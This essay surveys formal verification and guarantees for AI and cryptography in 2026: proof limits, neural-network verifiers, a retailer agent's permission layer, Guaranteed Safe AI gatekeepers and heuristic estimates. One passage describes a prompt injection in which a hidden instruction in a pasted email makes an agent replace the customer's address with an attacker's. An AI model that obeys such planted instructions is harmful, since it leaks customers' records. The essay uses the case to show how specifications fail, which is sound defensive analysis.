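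The encryption schemes in common use did not assume it. P may still differ from NP, and one-way functions may still exist. An attacker can write the search for a 128-bit AES key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has thousands of variables, so even an algorithm much faster than exponential in that number could take longer than trying every key. RSA remains usable even though mathematicians have known factoring methods faster than exponential for decades, but because of those methods its keys need thousands of bits, compared with 128 to 256 for AES.

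The most serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, working independently, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptography on which internet security depends. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not disclose their methods or name the algorithms.

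Others tried to work out which ones. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from its wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA and a larger curve might be adequate for now. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified RSA and the larger curve. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything with RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The New York Times then reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to Tangermann (2026),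 in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) describes the same report more narrowly, as a flaw in a weaker version of that cryptography.

If that is right, the proofs for elliptic-curve key agreement and signatures are still valid mathematics, but for the affected curves they no longer give any reason to think an attack is infeasible. One of the curves Valsorda names is P-256, which Bluetooth pairing uses, so even Lindell's version of the protocol would be in doubt. The one-time pad is unaffected because it needs no hardness assumption, and so is the proof for the scheme with nonces, which depends only on the cipher. But if two people agreed on their AES key using a weak curve, an eavesdropper who recorded the exchange could recover the key and read everything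 they encrypted with it.

There had also been a scare about the post-quantum standards a few days earlier. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers by Anthropic on lattices, the mathematics behind these standards. One gives a new attack that would run on a future quantum computer and need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice schemes.

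Withholding the name of a broken algorithm also reduces confidence in the sound ones. *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* (Wikström, 2019) had already worked out this effect. Suppose five independent, equally trusted assumptions each have a 1% chance of being broken within some period. If someone then shows convincingly that she has broken at least one, without saying which, the chance that any given one is broken rises to about 20%. Outsiders can no longer rely on any of them as much as before, even though four may still be sound. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced this damage by stating which standards were safe.

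### Theorems and real systems

Shoup, who found the gap in OAEP, once wrote that a security proof rules out every shortcut, so that an attacker's only option is "a full-frontal attack" on the underlying hard problem. Herley and van Oorschot object that a proof is about a mathematical system, while the attacker faces a real one. They argue that if "security" means something one can prove, it cannot also mean that no harm will occur in the world. Mathematics alone does not even establish that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key. If "more secure" means "longer", the claim is merely true by definition. Otherwise it depends on what attackers do, since neither key protects against a thief who copies it from a laptop.

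The objection is correct, but it applies to every use of mathematics in engineering. Herley and van Oorschot accept that deductions from well-tested premises, such as Newton's laws, lead to reliable predictions. They ask how far the properties of the mathematical system carry over to the real one. Böhme identifies nine kinds of obstacle that may prevent this.

| Obstacle | What goes wrong | Example from Böhme |
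|---|---|---|
| Unknown unknowns | Nobody thinks of a required property until an attacker exploits its absence | Timing in seL4 |
| Operationalisation | The precise version of a property covers only part of what people meant | A list of forbidden system calls misses other ways to run hostile code |
| Assumptions | A premise of the proof is false for the running system | Researchers found nine assumptions behind two provably secure hardware designs and exploited every one |
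| Abstractions | The attacker works at a lower level than the proof | A memory error in the most widely used code for the hash function SHA-3 let attackers run their own programs |
| Non-universal claims | A method examines only some of the possible runs | Years of automated testing missed a one-line division by zero in the security program Suricata |
| Fundamental limits | No algorithm can answer every question about every program | Rice's theorem, which says this of all non-trivial properties of program behaviour |
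| Infinite regress of trust | The tools that build or check the system are themselves faulty or malicious | Ken Thompson's compiler, which secretly inserts a flaw into the programs it compiles |
| Competing points of view | Other people's priorities conflict with security | Users find a protection too slow |
| Incentives | A system looks secure because nobody has had a reason to attack it | For several years, each new iPhone fell to hackers within weeks, since there was a large market for such attacks |

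Böhme concludes that people must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system. A long run of cases makes this presumption reasonable, although the nine obstacles are not equally serious. Rice's theorem, for example, rules out a single method that works for all programs, but researchers have still proved properties of seL4.

### Who checks the proof?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised an older objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result, but that nobody does this for long, tedious proofs about software. They concluded that such proofs could not earn the same trust and that program verification was "bound to fail".

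Cryptography has had a social process for checking proofs, but it has worked poorly. The gap in the OAEP proof, one of the best known in the field, lasted seven years. Koblitz and Menezes list ten major proofs with errors, seven of them from the proceedings of the two most prestigious conferences. They blame deadlines, the pressure to publish, and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read. In 2018 researchers posted an average of 24 papers a week to the field's main online archive, up from fewer than four in 2002.

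Computers can now do the tedious work of checking proofs. Koblitz and Menezes doubted in 2019 that this would help much. Koblitz had examined a computer-generated proof from 2006 for a simple signature scheme and found that it contained no reduction, only a formal version of an intuitive argument. Machine checking has advanced a great deal since then, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. That proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to search a long argument for a gap like the one in OAEP.

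People still have to check what the theorem says, as the cryptographer Matthew Green stresses in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Anyone can confirm the attack on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys, but a subtle speed-up against AES needs a formal proof, and the proof's worth depends on the theorem's wording. Böhme mentions that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in program verification, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to give two lectures on it. A computer would also have accepted Lindell's theorem if the proof had been formalised with abstract points.

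In response to De Millo and colleagues, Böhme proposes replacing their social process with a deliberate search for counterexamples. After proving that a system is secure, the developers attack the real system. If an attack succeeds, they identify the faulty property, assumption or part of the model, correct it, and prove the new version secure. They repeat this until nobody can find another attack.

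### Why proofs are still worth having

Böhme counts seL4 among the most secure systems, despite Spectre. Developers remove many bugs while working on a proof, and the finished proof rules out whole classes of attack. An attacker who wants to read another program's data on seL4 cannot exploit an ordinary programming error in the kernel's access checks and has to use something like processor timing. Failed proofs are useful too, because, as Koblitz and Menezes note, an obstacle in constructing a reduction may point to a real attack, which the designers can then prevent.

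Proofs also help when an assumption fails, because they show which systems depend on it. An engineer who learns that an elliptic curve is weak can move those systems to a scheme with a different assumption and leave the rest alone. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this ability to change algorithms, more than faith in any one of them, as the real measure of readiness. Hurst welcomes AI-assisted mathematics because it tests the assumptions. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, also argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

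For AI, the main lesson is that a proof shifts doubt from the reasoning to the model, the definition and the assumptions, where people can examine it. Suppose the retailer proves that its filter blocks every customer-service message containing another customer's record. A reviewer can then ask whether the model of a message omits attachments or images, as the Bluetooth proof omitted one of the coordinates. She can also ask whether the definition of a leak covers an agent that answers more slowly when a named person has an account, and what evidence shows that only the customer controls the account that receives the message. The same doubts apply to a filter with an excellent test record, but a list of test results helps her much less in finding them.

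## What can be formally proved about an AI system?

Formal verification means producing a computer-checked proof that a mathematical model of a system meets a written specification. For an AI agent, the system may be the neural network alone, the conventional software around it, or the agent together with the part of the world it acts on. A proof that includes the world would be the most valuable, because that is where harm happens, but so far the most useful proofs are about the conventional software.

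### Robustness of a network

A network that classifies images turns a list of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels, into a class such as "stop sign". Researchers call it locally robust at an input x if no input within a distance ε of x gets a different class. In symbols:

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, which is more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵. A proof covers all of these images, whereas tests can cover only a negligible share.

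The simplest proof method replaces every number with a range and calculates the range of each later result. Most networks that researchers verify use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, a tiny network might compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, each ReLU(x) does too. When the method subtracts one range from the other, the lowest result is 0 − 1 and the highest is 1 − 0, so it gives an output range of [−1, 1].

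This bound is sound because it contains the true output, but it is too loose to prove even that the output stays below 0.5. A textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), attributes the imprecision in a similar example to ranges not recording how values are related. Here, the method does not account for both terms coming from the same x. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this kind of imprecision affects ReLU networks in general when different inputs can lead to the same output, as they do in any classifier.

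One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces. Cutting it in half shrinks the bound for the tiny network to [−1/2, 1/2], and cutting it into 2ᵏ equal pieces shrinks the bound to [−1/2ᵏ, 1/2ᵏ]. This takes little computation for a single input number, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in an image gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

Better methods express the bounds as functions of x. If x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never below the line x/2 and never above the line (x + 1)/2. The output of the tiny network is then at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and, by symmetry, at least −1/2, whereas plain ranges again give [−1, 1]. The verifier can make the bound exact by treating positive and negative x separately. Both ReLUs equal x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, so the output is 0 in each case.

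Every ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let a verifier skip most of these, but no known method avoids this exponential growth for all networks, because a network can encode a logic puzzle such as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of three-term clauses, and the network represents true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. For each variable, the second output adds ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which, for inputs between 0 and 1, is 0 only when a is 0 or 1. Proving that no input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0 is therefore equivalent to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

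*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. An efficient verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently. The faster 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 does not overturn this, since P may still differ from NP. Because verification is so hard, verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness, which means they may fail to reach an answer about a true property, though they do not certify false ones.

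### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines linear bounds with case splits, as in the example above. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, solved 3,108 problems.

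The networks vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences, for example as asking whether the speaker is a robot | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's rewordings get the right class |
| ACAS Xu | Tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice, over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
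| ViT | Classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | No change of class if each value moves by at most 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | No change of class under small changes to the image |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | No change of class under changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

The ViT networks are the most relevant to AI agents because language models are also transformers. Their designers kept them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. Leading developers rarely disclose the size of their models, but the open model Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, 2026). That is about 13 million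 times as many as the larger ViT network.

The success rate of 94% does not generalise to other problems, because the organisers and participants choose the benchmarks. Some benchmarks exclude the easiest cases, and most set time limits of a few minutes. Stronger guarantees also reduce accuracy. In one benchmark of networks trained to be provably robust, the network for ε = 2/255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. For ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

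Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one did so 955 times. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the network in the proof differs slightly from the one that runs. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

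*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. It tries to certify that the model's next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the numbers representing the text change very slightly. The method relies on a safety multiplier. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the false certificates in the sample but lowered the headline certification rate from 54% to 40%. The researchers checked the multiplier by experiment, so the certificates are not proofs.

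Users do not shift numbers slightly, however. They type different words, and a safety claim has to cover all of them. GPT-2 distinguishes 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs of just eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to query every one. It recommends claims about sets of inputs with a structure that a verifier can exploit, such as all texts that fit a certain pattern. It also warns against simply limiting how fast a model's output can change with its input, because this would prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks need. (Other researchers hope to shorten proofs by first working out how a network reaches its answers.)

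Even proving that the retailer's model is robust would not prove that it is safe, because a model that consistently reveals a customer's address despite small changes to the request is also robust.

### A permission layer

The retailer can prove much more about the software around the model. Suppose a permission layer, written in ordinary code, controls everything the model reads and sends. When a customer logs in, the layer starts a session with an empty memory. During the session, it gives the model only that customer's records and sends replies only to the address on that customer's account. Suppose also that the model was not trained on any customer records.

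The retailer wants to prove that no message contains information from another customer's record, whatever the model outputs. The proof goes step by step through the session. At the start, the model has access only to the customer's own messages and records. Suppose this is still true after some number of steps. The text the model produces next can depend only on what it has read. If the text is a request for one of the customer's own records, the layer supplies it. If it is a request for anyone else's, the layer returns the same refusal whether or not the record exists. If it is a reply, the layer sends it to the address on the account. In each case, the model still has access only to the customer's own information, so this holds throughout the session.

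The proof treats the model only as a source of arbitrary text, so it holds for a model of any size, even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. The retailer can also replace the model without a new proof. As with the one-time pad, the guarantee comes from keeping the information away from whoever might misuse it. The layer does not need to interpret the text, whereas a filter that searches outgoing messages for other people's data would have to recognise every paraphrase. The drawback is that the agent cannot handle requests that legitimately involve two accounts, such as a question about a gift.

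The specification can still be wrong. Suppose the layer also lets the model update the customer's details. A customer pastes in an email containing a hidden instruction, and the model follows it, replacing the customer's address with the attacker's. The layer then sends the customer's records to the attacker. The theorem remains true, because the attacker's address is now the one on the account. The retailer should have specified that a change of address needs confirmation from the old address.

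A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. A layer that never sends anything would satisfy a rule against leaks, so the retailer must also specify that customers receive the records they ask for.

### Cheap proofs and scarce specifications

Proofs about software used to take enormous effort, as the one for seL4 did. DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed in its HACMS programme that such effort could be worthwhile. Verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter. But few organisations could put in that much effort.

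AI has greatly reduced the human labour needed for mathematical proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math (2026) reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

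People only need to confirm that the theorem those lines prove is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have been able to state precisely since 1859. The retailer's definition of a leak, however, may be only a week old, and it may fail to cover the change of address.

Programs are also harder to verify than these examples suggest, because a proof about a program needs many intermediate statements. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark gave early success rates for AI-written verified code, from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and expected them to rise soon. His group was also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. *ConVer* (2026) tested small AI models that write contracts, which are statements of what each part of a program requires and guarantees. With the best model, the system verified 7 of 11 difficult programs.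 The other four failed with every model because they needed more complex contracts than the models could write, and the researchers concluded that contract quality was the main constraint.

Writing the contracts inside a proof is a technical problem that better models may solve, since the computer rejects the proof if the contracts are inadequate. But it cannot check whether the overall specification captures what people want. In *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme's plan published in May 2026, Ammann writes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore also developing tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification before they approve it.

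### Guaranteed Safe AI

The permission layer's specification concerns messages and records, which are already data. But proving that an AI system will not cause a blackout while it controls an electricity grid first requires a description of the grid. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Steve Omohundro, Max Tegmark, Nora Ammann and others proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework for such proofs. It requires a world model (a mathematical description of the environment, used to predict the effects of the system's actions), a specification of which outcomes are safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

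The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set up a programme to develop the idea. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, starts from the fact that tests say little about questions outside the test set. Dalrymple wanted developers to meet a stronger condition before they deploy a system:

P(unsafe trajectory | C) ≤ p for every C in I

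Here C is a starting state of the environment, I is the set of all plausible starting states, and a trajectory is the course of events that follows. The words "for every" make this condition much stronger than a limit on the average failure rate. Suppose a system is safe from 99 starting states but fails half the time from one more. Its average failure rate across the 100 states is 0.5%, which would satisfy a limit of 1%, but it violates the stronger condition by a wide margin.

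The plan gives an example of a formal definition of harm: the probability that someone is harmed with the AI in control, but would not have been had the AI done nothing, must be below 1 in 10,000. This definition needs a world model that can compare what happens with and without the AI's actions. It also involves a moral choice, because an AI that could easily prevent a blackout but lets it happen has caused no harm under this definition.

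Proofs about probabilities often use a certificate, which is hard to find but easy to check. For example, suppose a water tank overflows at level 100. At each step, the level rises or falls by one unit with equal probability, and the controller safely shuts the process down if the level reaches 0. The certificate is a function V, equal to the level divided by 100. V is never negative, equals 1 when the tank overflows, and stays the same on average from one step to the next. A checker can verify these properties without simulating any trajectories. By a standard theorem, they imply that the probability of V ever reaching 1 is at most its starting value. From level 1, the probability of an overflow is therefore at most 1%. If the plausible starting levels go up to 5, the condition holds with p = 5%.

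Dalrymple planned for AI models to help experts write the world model and the specification, with people reviewing every change. Other models would search for certificates, and developers would train the controller so that its behaviour was easier to verify. A small, verified program would check the proof. The overall arrangement, which Dalrymple calls a gatekeeper, would allow deployment only if the proof was valid.

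If a complex controller cannot be verified in advance, a verifier can instead check, just before each action, that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterward. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over, and the previous check guarantees that it can recover from the current state. The safety of the whole run follows step by step, as in the proof about the permission layer, without any theorem about the complex controller.

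### Can anyone write the world model?

The tank's certificate depends on the level being equally likely to rise or fall. If the true chance of rising is 51%, the probability of an overflow from level 1 is about 4%, four times the proved limit. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argued in 2024 that such errors will make it fail, because proofs apply to symbols and nobody has an adequate model of the physical world. For example, engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain faults, but they had no proof that the lander would land. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none can guarantee that a car won't crash.

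Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. In the tank example, the model could allow any chance of rising up to 51%, and a different certificate would then prove a limit of about 4% for every chance in that range. This guarantee is weaker but still holds despite the error. Engineers can also monitor the running system and switch to a backup if the data depart from the model. This is a good answer where people understand the main causes of failure and can bound them. It does not help against a cause that the model omits, such as a crack in the tank, unless the monitor detects it in time.

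Omohundro replied more boldly that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has its own models based on it. Other participants in the debate objected that engineers rarely derive these models from fundamental physics. They choose approximations for each use and check them against experiments, so a proof about a bridge or a drone still rests on inductive premises.

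Dickson's second main objection is that many of the worst harms have no formal definition. Deciding whether a new DNA sequence is dangerous might require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, the leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation may be even harder to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

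Omohundro answered that a board of experts would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. He said he had never proposed to compute which sequences are harmful. His approach replaces an impossible specification with an easy one, much as the permission layer avoids having to recognise paraphrases. The board has to judge harm instead, and it may make mistakes or ban useful sequences. Ammann suggested a more ambitious test of whether any protein from a virus could help it enter a human cell. She accepted that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

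There is no comparable list of permitted sentences. Ammann conceded that the framework does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. She considers it better suited to electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. For the retailer, a proof can therefore cover which records the agent reads and where it sends them, but not whether its advice is misleading.

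Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that, for any reasonable set of axioms, some programs never do a certain thing although no proof from those axioms can show it. Omohundro therefore went too far when he claimed that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. The completeness theorem covers only statements that follow from the chosen axioms. He made a better, more practical argument that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design new ones with a proof in mind.

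The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dickson expected it to help with finding proofs, but in 2024 saw little sign that it would soon solve the problems of modelling and specification. The mathematical results of 2026, which came sooner than many people expected, support the prediction about proofs. They do not settle the question about modelling and specification, because proving a mathematical theorem requires no measurements of the world.

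Another objection is that a valid proof may not describe the product in use. A customer who receives a proof about a DNA machine cannot easily tell whether it covers the machine on her bench, and a user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the system at all. Dickson concluded that proofs would have to come with intensive, continuing inspections. Ammann lists the same problem among the open questions of the ARIA programme, and mentions cryptographic methods that might let outsiders check a proof without seeing confidential details.

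### ARIA changes course

ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated organisation to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper, but it cancelled the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so most of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. He had also come to think that probably no applicant would succeed. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools for AI systems to use, and its first demonstration might be a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations and other critical sites.

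The May 2026 plan confirmed the change. The programme moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to its tools. Its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives the total budget as £59 million. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a second reason for the change besides the speed of AI progress. The programme had originally hoped for an international consensus that people should use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. That consensus now seemed unlikely to come in time, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

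ARIA also dropped a planned round of larger projects on physical systems, but the smaller ones already under way would continue. It had wanted to show that people could get the benefits of powerful AI through a gatekeeper, with much less risk than from a general-purpose chatbot. The agency says this plan assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption had proved false. A gatekeeper offers little protection against someone who can get the same AI without it.

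None of these reasons is that the mathematics failed. But ARIA cancelled the larger physical projects before they began, so they provide no evidence about whether Dickson was right about world models. In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA instead asked one group of teams to build and verify security-critical components and another group to attack those components.

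## Can there be guarantees weaker than proof but stronger than judgement?

Verifiers can prove facts about small networks and about the software around large ones, but nobody can yet prove how a large language model behaves on all its inputs. Some researchers are therefore trying to relax the requirements of proof without relying on expert opinion. They have used knowledge of how a network works to shorten proofs, proposed rules for making estimates that may turn out to be wrong, and proved theorems about the training process rather than the trained model.

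### Compact proofs

The simplest way to prove how often a network answers correctly is to run it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs for networks small enough to check this way too. They trained 151 tiny transformers, differing only in their random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running one transformer on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

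The researchers then worked out how the models do it. A transformer assigns an amount of attention to each item in its input and combines the items accordingly. These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and they copy whatever they attend to. If the input contains 20 and 22, for example, 22 gets about 12 times as much attention as 20.

Knowing this structure reduces the number of cases to check. Take the input 5, 9, 40, 12. For transformers of this kind, the researchers proved that the model must be right on this input if it is right on all the simpler ones that keep the largest number (40) and the last (12) and fill the other places with at most one further number from the input. A proof therefore only has to cover inputs with up to three different numbers. To shorten it further, the researchers grouped similar inputs together and replaced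 parts of the network with simpler approximations. They tried 102 proof strategies in all, including these:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group inputs and bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use the crudest approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

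The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Even the last proof shows that the model does better than a program that always answers 63, which would be right only 6% of the time.

The bounds get worse because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. In these models, one simple pattern of attention is about 620 times as strong as the next. But when the researchers simplified each matrix behind it separately and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof established nothing. The range method had the same problem with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers.

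Compact proofs need no counterpart to a hardness assumption, because a mistaken explanation of the model can make the bound looser but not false. It is not yet known whether large models have explanations complete enough to give useful bounds. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since obtained such proofs for transformers that do modular addition and related operations, but they wrote the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to extending the method to larger models. A proof of safety would also need a specification as clear as "largest number".

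### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case, because leftover errors usually have little to do with one another and so largely cancel. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study the general form of this reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They propose estimating the average of XY as the product of the averages of X and Y when those averages are known but nothing is known about how X and Y are related. They call this kind of argument a heuristic argument. It follows rules, but unlike a proof, it may need revision when someone points out new structure.

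The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of x and of x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding up these probabilities for every x below a million gives an estimate of about 6,200 pairs.

But whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 12,500. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If x and x + 2 were independent, the chance that 3 divides neither would be (2/3)² = 4/9, but the true chance is 1/3, because x has to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Each larger prime p multiplies it by (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which is slightly below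 1. All the corrections together give about 8,250, and the actual number is 8,169.

The same reasoning fails for primes that differ by 1. It again predicts about 6,200 pairs below a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in total. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the independence assumption is wrong.

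Christiano and colleagues would like a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties that this heuristic estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- If someone proves that a quantity is never negative, an argument based on the proof keeps the estimate from being negative.
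- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- Its estimate of a product is the product of its estimates, unless some argument relates the factors.

These rules exclude some natural methods. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. An estimator that takes the midpoint between proved bounds gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must be true.

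The three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties and could state two of them only informally. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its researchers tried to make this precise but rejected the result, as they explain in *Research update*.

The list does not require that every valid argument improve the estimate, because valid arguments sometimes make it worse. The first correction for twin primes was valid, but it turned an estimate 1,900 too low into one 4,300 too high. A developer could therefore push an estimated failure rate up or down by choosing which valid arguments to present. A proved upper limit on the failure rate remains true even if the developer leaves out other arguments.

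### Estimates for neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to use heuristic arguments to find failures too rare for testing. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a harmful output that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding one such output by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply them. But if the conditions are not independent, because a single cause can trigger all three, the true probability could be a trillion times higher than the estimate.

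ARC's central conjecture is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an estimator do at least as well as random testing with the same amount of compute. The estimator must be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined but which roughly means that it never relies on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a heuristic argument estimates a network's average output as 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. The estimator should include those 100 outputs in its average but keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs.

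In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights by passing a statistical description of the inputs through the network, layer by layer. Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) then each average about 0.40, so presuming they are independent gives about 0.16 for the average of their product. The true value is 0, because one of them is always 0. Tracking their covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, corrects the error. More elaborate versions of the method also track relationships among three or four quantities.

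For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the new method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. Sampling with N inputs gives almost no information about probabilities well below 1/N, but with a similar amount of arithmetic the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%.

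Training creates relationships between units that this method does not track. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and the step from random to trained networks is still missing. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member of the group writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about using such structure. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, the largest trained network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

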